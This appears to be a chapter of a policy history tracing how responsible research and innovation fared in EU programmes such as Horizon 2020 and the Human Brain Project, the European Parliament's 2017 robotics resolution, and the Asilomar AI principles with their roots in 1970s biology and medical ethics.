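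## Horizon 2020 and the Human Brain Project

EPSRC could delay the balloon test because it was funding it. The European Commission had the same kind of power over far more research. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, had a budget of nearly 80 billion euros. The Commission made RRI a "cross-cutting issue" that every part of the programme should take into account, and also gave it a programme of its own, Science with and for Society (SwafS). According to Owen and colleagues, the Commission earmarked 462 million euros for SwafS, and about 150 RRI projects would receive funding by 2020.

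That was still only about 0.6 percent of the Horizon 2020 budget, so the policy could succeed only if it affected how the rest was spent. RRI also had competition, because the Commission named fifteen cross-cutting issues, including climate change, the involvement of small companies and the attractiveness of research as a career.

### How the vision became the keys

In November 2014 the Commission sponsored a conference in Rome on RRI. A footnote to the participants' declaration listed the six RRI keys: public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access and governance. Owen and colleagues recall that academics "scratched their heads" at the list. Von Schomberg's definition and the four British dimensions contained little or nothing about open access to publications, science education or gender.

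The keys were already headings in Science in Society, the programme that SwafS replaced, so officials could continue the same work under a new name. The consultancy Technopolis (2012), which evaluated the older programme, supports this account. It listed ethics, governance, public engagement, and the inclusion of women and young people in research among the programme's priorities, and described RRI as the Commission's new way of thinking about the challenges that the programme had already been tackling.

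Officials could also measure the keys. A project can report how many women it employs or how many of its articles are free to read, but responsiveness is harder to report. Officials later dropped governance because it was too hard to put into practice, leaving five keys, although many evaluators still counted six. A 2013 Commission paper had set out four options for RRI, from business as usual to binding legislation. The Commission chose the second mildest, "improved business as usual".

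Owen and colleagues regret the choice, but they accept that researchers understood the keys and that gender inequality in science needed attention. The keys left out the purpose of the research. A consortium developing facial recognition could have satisfied all five by hiring equal numbers of women and men, publishing openly, visiting schools, obtaining ethics approval and holding a public lecture, without anyone asking whether the people whose faces it scanned wanted the system.

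Much of the SwafS money went to separate activities of this kind. A summary from the University of Deusto lists research integrity, science careers, citizen science and science communication among the things SwafS funded. Some of the science education projects produced online lessons to encourage young people to choose scientific careers. These lessons may well be useful, but they do little to change the direction of innovation.

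### A small circle of advocates

By the time Horizon 2020 began, RRI had lost some of its supporters inside the Commission. Von Schomberg left the department in charge of it in 2012, and others soon followed. Owen and colleagues write that the remaining staff had neither the means nor the backing to take the policy much beyond the keys. In 2015 Carlos Moedas, the new research commissioner, set out different priorities under the slogan "Open Innovation, Open Science, Open to the World". EU governments adopted the open science agenda the following year. Open science shared RRI's interest in access and participation, but it was also meant to make science faster and more reliable, and it did not require anyone to question an innovation's purpose.

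A policy with many independent supporters might have survived these departures. In *Two tribes or more?*, Randles, Tancoigne and Joly (2022) used citations to find out who had shaped this one. They searched Google Scholar for the exact phrase "responsible research and innovation" and found 548 items dated up to April 2014. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they obtained the full text of 97. Of these, 79 cited someone when introducing the term, most often von Schomberg, the consultant Hilary Sutcliffe or Richard Owen.

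Only 27 of the documents, with 38 authors between them, discussed the concept in any depth. Half of these authors had taken part in projects under the previous EU research programme, and a third held positions connected with national or European science policy. Randles and colleagues conclude that a small number of actors dominated the policy. They also mapped 4,585 academic publications on responsibility in science, most of them about misconduct, research ethics or risk. Owen was the only author from the strand on responsible innovation who was also a key figure in the RRI documents.

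The search stopped just as Horizon 2020 was starting, so it cannot show how much the circle widened once the funding arrived. Owen and colleagues believe it did, and count the community of researchers and practitioners among RRI's most lasting results. But the citation study helps explain why the policy was fragile. The people who defined RRI also advised on it and received grants to study it, and few outsiders had a reason to defend it when the Commission's priorities changed.

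### Thirty-six indicators

The Commission still wanted to know whether RRI was working. In 2015 an expert group under Roger Strand proposed indicators for the keys and tried to recover some of RRI's original ambition by adding social justice and sustainability. A separate study, MoRRI (2014–2018), built the main monitoring system. Its *Metrics and indicators of responsible research and innovation* (2015) settled on 36 indicators. The project's final report, *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018), kept 25 that had held up in statistical tests and used them to sort the EU's members into four groups.

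The results for gender show that the scores are hard to interpret, because a good score might have nothing to do with RRI. Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovenia and their neighbours did well on the position of women in science but poorly on policies to improve it. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom scored above average on most indicators but low on the position of women. Peter and colleagues suggest that some countries saw no problem to address because the history of their labour markets had favoured women in science.

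Most of the evidence on benefits came from asking researchers what they had noticed. They mentioned greater visibility among colleagues, new research topics and faster spread of knowledge. Peter and colleagues recommended that future studies trace observable benefits to particular activities instead of only recording perceived ones.

The successor project, SUPER MoRRI, ran from 2019 to 2023 and largely stopped trying to prove such connections. In *SUPER MoRRI Final Report*, Lindner, Woolley and colleagues (2024) argue that no indicator is valid in every context, and that in a system with many actors and long delays nobody can attribute a high-level impact to one cause with certainty. This argument is reasonable for a national economy or a whole research system, but weaker for a single project, where an evaluator could look for a design that changed after a consultation and ask the people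 who changed it why.

### What reached the projects

In *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (*Science*, July 2020), Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues traced RRI through Horizon 2020, from policy statements to funded projects. They read the official documents for all 19 parts of the programme, including calls for proposals, application templates and evaluation criteria, and interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups. They also used software to count 10 to 12 keywords for each of RRI's six keys in the stated objectives of 13,644 projects from the EU's public database.

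RRI appeared in Horizon 2020's strategies and general descriptions, was less common in its calls for proposals, and was largely absent from the criteria that reviewers used to choose winners. Applicants therefore had little consistent reason to take it seriously. People who did refer to RRI mostly misunderstood it or used it as an empty phrase. Novitzky and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 funding, the vast majority of whom did not know the concept.

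Novitzky and colleagues put spending on RRI at 1.88 billion euros across more than 1,100 projects, much more than the SwafS budget. This was a little over 2 percent of the Horizon 2020 budget. They counted projects anywhere in Horizon 2020 that related to some dimension of RRI, so a project could qualify by dealing with only one key.

The study is, by its own account, a snapshot that cannot establish causes, and its sample is far smaller than the nearly 35,000 projects the Commission went on to fund. Counting keywords also misses teams that consult patients without using the expected words, and includes teams that copy those words from the call. But the reviewers' criteria are a matter of record, and the study's strongest finding is that they did not mention RRI.

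*Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers resisted RRI. It draws on 112 interviews about eight parts of the programme. Most of those parts had no meaningful or systematic RRI. The European Research Council, which had 13 billion euros for basic research, judged proposals only on scientific excellence, and its programme documents never used the term. One interviewee complained that RRI took up space in an application that could have been used to show the quality of the science. Others thought a duty to society might threaten scientific freedom.

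The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for training and mobility, looked more favourable. Their programme texts mentioned RRI from 2016, and more than 40 percent of the researchers they supported were women. But their evaluators, who judged the quality of the research, had instructions not to consider ethical issues, which a separate board handled. Interviewees said that applicants responded by filling in the boxes of an ethics table, and that "public engagement" usually meant telling the public about the research.

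Both studies came out of NewHoRRIzon, the kind of project SwafS was set up to fund, and they share several authors. Three of the *Science* article's authors had also worked on MoRRI. The second study therefore helps explain the first study's findings more than it independently confirms them. However, the researchers believed in RRI and depended on its funding, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure except to support their argument for more RRI.

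### The Commission's own evaluation

SwafS had a target of 100 "institutional change actions", such as a university adopting a new policy on public engagement. Budraitis, Dėlkutė and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation study on Excellent Science in the European Framework Programmes*, a report the European Commission ordered from consultants, found 841 reported changes. The Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) gives 381 for the same indicator.

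Both numbers are well above the target, but neither is easy to trust. By May 2021 the agency managing the grants had checked 1,041 items that projects had reported and rejected 29 percent of them, because the project had not caused the change, the change was not meant to last beyond the grant, or the description was too unclear to judge. Budraitis and colleagues add that 71 percent of the reported changes concerned the project itself or the organisation hosting it, which is a much narrower effect than reforming European science.

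The Commission called the evidence on institutional change mixed. It credited SwafS with helping 206 organisations draw up gender equality plans, and noted that 19 member states had at least one research funder with an open access policy. It said that these countries had followed the EU's example, although open access also had advocates unconnected with RRI. Civil society organisations made up 6 percent of Horizon 2020 participants but received only 4 percent of the money, which suggests that they mostly had minor roles such as communication.

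The clearest success was open access. Horizon 2020 required its researchers to make their publications freely available, and 82 percent of the publications were. Budraitis and colleagues attribute this rate, which is comparable to those of other funders with advanced open access policies, to the programme's principles and requirements. Projects had no comparable requirement to act on what the public told them.

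### Ethics inside the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project (HBP) gave RRI staff and a budget inside a scientific project, which RRI lacked in most of Horizon 2020. The HBP ran from 2013 to 2023, received about 400 million euros from the EU, and used computers to study and simulate the brain. More than 750 scientists and engineers at 114 institutions in 24 European countries took part. The work ranged from animal experiments to research that raised the possibility of conscious machines, so the project included an Ethics and Society programme from the beginning.

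*Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) describes how the programme, which followed AREA, divided its work into four parts. A foresight group at King's College London studied possible futures for medicine, neuroscience and computing. Philosophers examined what brain research might mean for ideas such as consciousness and identity. A third group consulted the public, and a fourth gave scientists practical support with ethics, including discussions called ethics dialogues.

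The public engagement work has a documented link to technology assessment. The Danish Board of Technology, formerly the Danish parliament's technology assessment body, took part in the HBP, and the board's director, Lars Klüver, co-wrote the article on neurorobotics. The board had led PACITA, the project that presented RRI as a continuation of technology assessment.

Neurorobotics is one example of what the ethics researchers worked on. A neuroroboticist connects a computer model of part of the brain to a physical or simulated robot. The model receives signals from the robot's sensors and moves its limbs, which changes what the sensors detect next. A researcher studying Parkinson's disease could damage part of the model and watch how the robot's movement deteriorates, which might replace some experiments on animals. The same research could also produce military robots, or factory robots that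 perceive people well enough to work fast beside them.

This last possibility, known as dual use, was difficult for the HBP because its software, brain atlases and computing platforms were open to outsiders. Horizon 2020 funded only research with an exclusive focus on civil applications, but this rule applied to the project's own work, so a military laboratory could still adapt software that the project had published. The ethics programme's opinion on "responsible dual use" therefore took a broader view than the EU's policy, covering political, security and intelligence uses as well as military ones. It borrowed from American rules on life science research that could cause serious harm. Two of the keys conflicted here, because open access makes misuse easier and ethics may require limiting access.

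Researchers wanted to combine brain scans and medical records from many hospitals and countries, but patients had consented under different rules and for different purposes. The HBP set up a data governance working group, which included ethics researchers, to address questions such as who may use the data and how to protect the people it describes.

The documented changes in the HBP are mostly organisational. The project paid for ethics staff, gave them their own work packages and had scientists meet them regularly. Roboticists from Munich and Maastricht wrote the neurorobotics article with the ethicists, which is evidence that scientists took up the ethics work. The foresight studies and the opinion on dual use are outputs, and do not by themselves show that the work had an effect. Evidence of an effect would be engineers removing a platform feature, or the project refusing a partner or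 withholding a dataset, because of this work. The neurorobotics article could hardly supply such evidence, since it is about what the field might one day do. Most published accounts of the ethics programme come from people who worked in it.

The biggest change in the HBP came from pressure by scientists, although its ethics programme was already at work. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, complaining about the project's narrow scientific approach and opaque management and threatening a boycott. A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research centre, upheld much of the criticism in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership structure. In its evaluation of Horizon 2020, the Commission praises the HBP for the scale of its collaboration and the six computing platforms it built, but these achievements are little evidence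 of how well it handled ethics.

### SHERPA, SIENNA and ethics by design

Some of the same people then turned to AI. Bernd Stahl, a scholar of computer ethics at De Montfort University in Leicester, had worked in the HBP and was one of the few authors Randles and colleagues found writing regularly about RRI. From 2018 to 2021 he led SHERPA, a project on the ethics of systems that combine AI with large amounts of data. The philosopher Philip Brey at the University of Twente led a parallel project, SIENNA, from 2017 to 2021, which covered human genomics and human enhancement as well as AI and robotics.

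SwafS paid for both projects, so they link RRI to AI ethics through funding as well as people. RRI's link to the Commission's expert group on AI is weaker. Tabarés and colleagues say that RRI investment supported the group's 2019 work, but they do not identify a grant. Members of the HBP later tried out the group's assessment list on neuroinformatics research, which links AI ethics back to RRI.

SHERPA studied organisations that already used such systems, wrote scenarios about future systems, surveyed experts and produced guidelines for developers and users. SIENNA combined legal and philosophical analysis with public surveys and citizen panels. In November 2021 the Commission published guidance that built on both projects, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*. Brey and his colleague Brandt Dainow had developed the approach.

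Ethics by design means turning ethical principles into tasks for engineers at each stage of development. The guidance starts from six principles: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. It derives more specific requirements from them and assigns these to steps in a typical software project.

Suppose a consortium wants to build software that ranks job applicants. It would first examine the objective, and might decide that only a person should reject applicants. The requirements would then include a way for recruiters to see the reasons for a ranking and overrule it. When collecting data, the team would check whether past hiring decisions had disadvantaged women or older people. It would choose a design whose results it could explain, and before release it would compare the errors for different groups of applicants.

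This is more useful to a programmer than an instruction to anticipate and reflect, though it is narrower than AREA. The team examines the software's purpose at the start, but most of the later work assumes that the software will exist. The procedure does not require the consortium to ask job applicants whether they want a machine to rank them, or to stop if they say no.

The Commission's ethics review of proposals is a stronger instrument. Applicants for EU research funding fill in a self-assessment, and experts then screen the proposals being considered for funding. They can clear a project, attach conditions that become part of the grant agreement, or ask for a fuller assessment. The Commission can reject an ethically unacceptable project or end one that has already started. For Horizon Europe, which followed Horizon 2020 in 2021, it added a separate AI heading to the self-assessment, and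 applicants can use ethics by design to show how they will deal with ethical problems.

The arrangement resembles the stage-gate for the British balloon, but EPSRC's panel reviewed one experiment and asked for evidence of public views, whereas EU reviewers assess many proposals and look mainly for breaches of rights, law and research ethics. The new heading is evidence of uptake because it made AI a regular subject of the review. Finding out whether reviewers have improved AI projects would require comparing proposals before and after review. Experience in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions suggests that applicants may treat the form as paperwork.

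### What is left in 2026

The Commission did not continue SwafS as a separate programme in Horizon Europe, which runs until 2027. Lindner and colleagues report that political commitment to RRI changed direction after Horizon 2020 and in some respects fell significantly. Under the Horizon Europe regulation, citizens and civil society should still help to create "responsible research and innovation agendas and contents", but Owen and colleagues find that RRI is far less visible than before.

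Several of the RRI keys have done better than RRI itself. Most universities and public research bodies now need a gender equality plan to receive Horizon Europe money. Open science is now part of the scientific excellence criterion, which RRI never was in Horizon 2020, and reviewers can consider citizen involvement under the same criterion. Ethics review has expanded to cover AI. Budraitis and colleagues recommended separating the keys in this way, arguing that researchers understood them more easily than RRI as a whole and that each could have a clear target.

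Public involvement has gained the least from it. A gender equality plan is a condition of eligibility, and it is easy to check whether a publication is free to read, but a promise to consult citizens may only earn a proposal a better score.

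## Parliamentary technology assessment and the 2017 robotics resolution

EPSRC and the European Commission could attach conditions to the research they funded. A parliamentary technology assessment office has no such budget, so its influence depends on whether politicians use its advice. One of these offices, in the European Parliament, helped write a code of ethics for robotics, which members adopted in February 2017, more than a year before the Commission appointed its expert group on AI.

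### A foresight study for legislators

The European Parliament's technology assessment office is called STOA (Science and Technology Options Assessment). According to Casiraghi, it was created partly to balance the Parliament against the Commission on questions of technology, much as the US Office of Technology Assessment was meant to balance Congress against the president. In 2016 a panel of 24 members from different committees oversaw STOA, and staff in the Parliament's research service managed its studies. In 2014 and 2015 the staff developed a foresight method for looking 30 to 50 years ahead. One of the method's first trials was a study of the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which are networked computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world.

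The Parliament's legal affairs committee had asked for the study. In January 2015 it had set up a working group on robots and AI under Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, with the main aim of drafting rules of civil law, which covers matters such as contracts and compensation for damage. The STOA study was to supply the group with evidence. Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), in *How will robots change our lives*, describe three phases:

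1. In a "technical horizon scan", experts wrote briefing papers on seven areas, including healthcare, farming, transport and security, and listed the likely social, economic, legal and ethical effects in each.
2. Technical experts and social scientists then looked for "soft impacts", such as changes in how people care for one another, and wrote scenarios of possible futures up to 2050.
3. In "legal backcasting", the team worked backwards from the scenarios to the laws that legislators might have to change.

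Van Woensel and colleagues mention a driverless car that takes a child to school alone. The horizon scan would record the promised fuel and time savings and the gain in safety. A scenario could then include an accident, and backcasting from it would identify a question for a particular committee, namely who pays when no adult was in the car.

STOA's companion briefing to the study listed the likely issues, the committees concerned and the legislation that might need revision in each of seven policy areas. The study itself proposed no new laws. The broader conclusions were that safety rules needed updating for machines that work close to people, and that the new systems raised questions of liability, privacy and data ownership. Some effects did not fit the procedure of matching issues to committees and laws. A summary of the study, published with Henshaw and van Barneveld's *CPS for community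 security and safety* (2016), explains that people often dispute whether an impact is harmful, who should answer for it, and whether it is a public matter.

Van Woensel and colleagues mention no lay citizens among the participants. The second phase was meant to identify future public concerns, but it relied on specialists to imagine them. The British balloon project, by contrast, had consulted 32 members of the public.

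### What the Parliament took from the study

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017). Delvaux published a draft of such a request on 31 May 2016, and the full Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 February 2017. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, while EU Reporter gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions.

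The influence of the STOA study is visible in the wording of the draft, Delvaux's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). The draft does not cite the study, which STOA announced a month later, but it uses the study's term "soft impacts" to warn about effects on human dignity if robots replace human care. The study's workshops were already over when the draft appeared. Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament. Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems* (2016) dates the one on scenarios to 18 February.

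The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), drops the term "soft impacts" but cites the study in its preamble. It also calls for a common EU definition of cyber-physical systems, a term absent from the draft, and uses the term again in passages on medical implants and energy networks. Between the draft and the final text, members used the study in their amendments. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's documents, records one from the internal market committee in September 2016 that cites the study to support the claim that robots could give Europe a competitive advantage, but takes up little of the study's ethical concerns.

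### The Charter on Robotics

The resolution credits STOA's staff with helping to draw up its annex, the Charter on Robotics. The Charter's main part is a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, covering all robotics research and development. Its four principles are that robots should act in people's best interests, that they should not harm people, that people should be able to make an informed and free decision about dealing with a robot, and that the benefits of robotics should be fairly distributed, in particular by making care robots affordable.

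The code requires engineers to respect fundamental rights and privacy, take precautions in proportion to the risk, include those affected in decisions, and remain accountable for the effects of their work. It recommends that they design robots whose actions can be undone. It also says that research funders should request a risk assessment with every proposal, which would have given the code some force, since funders can refuse funding.

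A second code sets out how research ethics committees should review robotics projects. Two "licences", which are instructions rather than permits, address designers and users. Designers should fit robots with a kill switch, make the robots' decisions traceable, ensure that people can tell they are robots, and get an ethics committee's approval before testing them in a real environment. Users may not collect personal information without explicit consent or turn a robot into a weapon.

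Although the Charter came through an assessment office, much of its wording is older and comes from elsewhere:

- The four principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice are those of medical ethics. Casiraghi traces them to the Belmont Report, which an American commission published in 1979 after a series of research scandals, and to the textbook in which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed its ideas.
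- Precaution, inclusiveness and accountability are also headings in the European Commission's *Code of Conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2008). The Charter repeats that code's contested clause on accountability to "present and future generations", with robotics in place of nanotechnology.
- The statement that "humans, not robots" are the responsible agents matches the second of the five British rules from the 2010 retreat. The instruction that designers should treat robots as products and use processes that ensure safety matches the third.
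- Much of the two licences follows Riek and Howard, in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, a paper that a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame presented at an American conference in 2014. The kill switches, the "trustworthy system design principles" and the advice to turn off video monitors during intimate procedures are all there.

The resolution does not name any of these sources, but the overlaps are too close for coincidence. The nanotechnology code matters most because it was part of the same effort that produced RRI, so the Charter contains text from RRI's early history. The Charter also says that it will strengthen "responsible innovation efforts" in robotics. But copying clauses is not the same as adopting a method, and some of the copying was careless. Riek and Howard wrote their principle of respect for human frailty for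 people who design, study and sell robots. The Charter put it in the licence for users, where it is unclear how a robot's owner should apply it.

Between the draft and the final version, members added a recommendation to consult a large European project on robotics and brain research when writing the framework. The description fits the Human Brain Project, but the resolution does not name it.

### An agency, a register and electronic persons

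The proposals with legal force came from the legal affairs committee's work on liability. Van Woensel and colleagues, describing the STOA study, list liability among the open questions, but not an agency, a register or legal personality for robots. Legal scholars had already been working on such questions. RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the regulation of robots, had tried to align its research with RRI, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. RoboLaw is a plausible source for some of the proposals, but the resolution does not cite it.

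The resolution considers what should happen when a robot that learns from experience injures someone. It argues that existing rules work if the injured person can trace the damage to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have prevented it, but may fail if the robot's own learning led to the accident. One solution it suggests is compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for uninsured cases. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, so that an injured person could find out who had contributed and how much the fund would cover.

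The resolution went further by asking the Commission to consider creating electronic personhood in the long run for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be responsible for "making good any damage they may cause". The status would be similar to that of a company, which is a legal person and can own assets and pay compensation separately from its shareholders. Supporters could say that victims would always have someone to claim against, but the money would still have to come from people, and the same list of options included limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund. The idea also fits badly with the Charter's statement that humans are the responsible agents, and with another paragraph of the resolution, under which responsibility must for now lie with a human.

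The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had commissioned a separate study, *European civil law rules in robotics*, in which the law scholar Nathalie Nevejans rejected personhood for robots. The final text was more cautious than Delvaux's draft on this and most other points.

| Proposal | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU agency for robotics and AI | Calls for its creation | Asks the Commission to consider it | No agency; in 2024 the Commission set up an AI Office within its own departments |
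| Register of advanced robots | The EU should introduce one | Only where necessary, for specific categories | No register of robots; the AI Act of 2024 provided for a database of high-risk AI systems |
| Electronic personhood | An option, with "specific rights and obligations" | An option "in the long run", limited to paying for damage | The Commission never proposed it |
| Liability for damage | Strict liability (no need to prove fault) as the rule | The Commission should choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach | The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 |
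| Charter on Robotics | Commission should take it into account | The same | The Commission did not adopt it and had its own expert group write guidelines |

The final resolution omitted two proposals from Delvaux's draft. One would have required companies to disclose how many smart robots they used and how much they saved in social security contributions, and the other urged governments to seriously consider a basic income.

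Personhood attracted most of the attention. The Robohub op-ed *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called this a great shame, because it considered the code asking designers to research and innovate responsibly more important. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose personhood. An expert group advising the Commission on liability found it unnecessary in 2019, and the Parliament itself rejected it in a 2020 resolution on liability.

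That second resolution also repeated the request for liability rules, and the Commission's 2022 proposal followed it. In 2024 the EU adopted a revised product liability directive that covers software. Liability is therefore the only subject on which the 2017 resolution began a continuous line of legislative work, although STOA's study was only one of several influences on it. The AI Office and the database resemble the agency and the register, but they concern AI systems generally, and the resemblance does not show that the Commission took them from the resolution.

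### The Rathenau Institute and the Council of Europe

The Dutch technology assessment office, now called the Rathenau Institute, had a more direct route to politicians. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is made up of members of national parliaments. One of its committees asked the institute for a report on human rights in the robot age, which Rinie van Est, Joost Gerritsen and Linda Kool completed in 2017. They examined the effects of robots, AI and virtual reality on rights such as privacy, dignity and a fair trial, and concluded that two new rights might be needed: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached by technology, and a right to meaningful human contact, for instance in the care of elderly people.

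In April 2017 the Assembly adopted a recommendation on AI and human rights that took up both ideas. It supported a right to refuse profiling, location tracking and influence by a digital "coach", and a right for elderly and disabled people to choose contact with a human being over a robot in their care. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member responsible for the text, also headed the French parliament's technology assessment office. The commissioned report and Le Déaut's two roles therefore both connect parliamentary technology assessment to the recommendation.

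However, the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not establish either right. Under its closest provision, governments should seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

### How often politicians use the advice

Casiraghi draws on the 1995 study to explain why politicians in Brussels neglected the assessments. The EU's initiatives had little political standing, too little knowledge of how decisions were made and few opportunities to learn. They were also so small that the quality of their work suffered, and politicians did not take them seriously. Casiraghi does not count how many assessments politicians used or ignored.

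Counting is difficult partly because researchers disagree on what to count. In the early 2000s TAMI, a European project on the methods and impact of technology assessment, argued that an assessment can succeed by adding to knowledge or changing opinions, even if it does not lead to a decision. By that standard, STOA's study succeeded because members cited it. A stricter test is whether the Parliament would have voted differently without the study, and the texts suggest that the main legal requests would have been much the same.

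STOA avoided two of the weaknesses found in 1995, because a committee had requested its study and the work was under way while that committee was drafting its own text. Timing and demand also helped the Rathenau Institute. But in both cases the politicians who used the advice could only pass it on to the Commission or to governments, which were free to ignore it.

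## The Asilomar principles and the documents that followed

In January 2017, a month before the European Parliament adopted its Charter on Robotics, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published 23 principles for AI. FLI, a non-profit founded in 2014, works to reduce catastrophic risks from new technologies. The principles draw most obviously on a 1975 meeting of molecular biologists, not on European research policy. Many of the documents that followed borrowed from medical ethics, which also took its modern form in the 1970s.

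### How 150 people agreed on 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. FLI's staff compiled a long list of views on how people should manage AI, looked for overlaps, and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list substantially. At the conference, small groups discussed the drafts, added new principles and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. In a final survey, all the participants said how far they supported each version. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of them.

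A list drawn up this way can include little that is divisive, and people can support the same principle for different reasons. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might be close, because he worried more about lost jobs. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

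The conference was held by invitation at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director attended, put attendance at 150. The programme and guest list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company. Elon Musk was both a guest and a sponsor. Philosophers and researchers concerned with human extinction were also well represented. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels (CSER, 2017).

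A few guests had links to the older traditions. Margaret Boden, the first-named author of the British principles of robotics, sat on the panel on ethics. Andrew Maynard, a scholar of risk and nanotechnology, worked at Arizona State University, the home of anticipatory governance. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist with an FLI grant, led a project at The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, that resulted in *Control and Responsible Innovation*. These links are documented, but there is no sign that any of these guests brought a method from responsible innovation into the drafting.

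Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that leading critics of the AI industry were absent from the Asilomar conference. They are partly mistaken. Meredith Whittaker, whom they list, appears in FLI's group photograph, and her colleague Kate Crawford spoke on a panel. Speakers also came from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. The objection applies better to the general public, who had no part in setting the agenda or writing the principles.

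The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are divided into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The first group covers research funding and cooperation on safety. The second covers familiar values such as safety, privacy and shared benefit. The third covers catastrophic risks, systems that improve themselves, and superintelligence. The principles have since collected more than 5,700 signatures, but signers do not commit to any particular action. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, an early critique, pointed out that the public would have to trust the technology elite to resolve the principles' ambiguities fairly.

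### The biologists' meeting of 1975

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects bacteria found in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what might happen if the modified virus escaped from a laboratory. In 1974 a committee under Berg called for a pause in such research, and biologists observed it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar for four days to agree on how work could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

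This last step gave the biologists' rules much of their force, because a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grant. Similarly, the SPICE team could not fly its balloon without EPSRC's money. FLI also gave grants, but the companies represented at its conference did not need them.

FLI does not mention the biologists in its account of the drafting, but it probably borrowed from them deliberately, since it used the same venue, limited attendance to invited participants and published expert principles at the end. Others had already copied the format, including the organisers of a 2010 Asilomar conference on geoengineering. The biologists had paused their work before they met, but FLI did not call for a pause on the largest AI systems until March 2023, six years after its conference. Its open letter quoted one of the Asilomar principles, which counts as uptake, though by the organisation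 that had published them.

Many scientists regard the 1975 meeting as a model of self-regulation that headed off harsher laws, and critics dislike it for much the same reason. Stilgoe notes in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that people call it a milestone in responsible innovation, although the researchers whom the guidelines would govern had set the agenda. The agenda covered laboratory safety but not who would own the technology or what it was for. In 2000, veterans of the meeting gathered with lawyers, ethicists and historians and concluded that the model no longer suited new technologies. They cited the dispute over GM food and the commercial interests that many of the scientists now had. Berg wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".

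By Berg's test, AI was a poor candidate for the Asilomar model in 2017. FLI and the European officials behind RRI also drew opposite lessons from genetic engineering. The officials took GM food as a warning that experts could not settle such questions among themselves, while FLI held its conference at Asilomar, where experts had done so.

### Four principles from medicine

The other line of descent begins in Tuskegee, Alabama, where US government researchers followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated, even after a cure was available. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that set up a commission on research ethics. The commission's Belmont Report named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. Tom Beauchamp, who worked for the commission, was also writing a textbook with James Childress. They narrowed respect for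 persons to respect for autonomy and made non-maleficence (not doing harm) a separate principle, for a total of four.

Their approach, called principlism, does not rank the four principles. Suppose a patient refuses an operation that would probably save her life. Beneficence favours operating, but autonomy favours respecting her refusal. Her doctors have to work out what each principle requires in her case, for instance by checking that she understands the risks, and then weigh the principles against each other. Principlism gives a surgeon, a hospital lawyer and a priest a shared vocabulary for arguing about the answer, though it does not supply one.

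In 2000 the sociologist John Evans argued that principlism, which judges cases against a short, fixed list of principles, spread because government bodies had to justify decisions to citizens who did not share a religion or philosophy. The list let officials sort every objection under a few headings and show that they had considered each one. Von Schomberg based RRI on the aims in the EU treaty for much the same reason.

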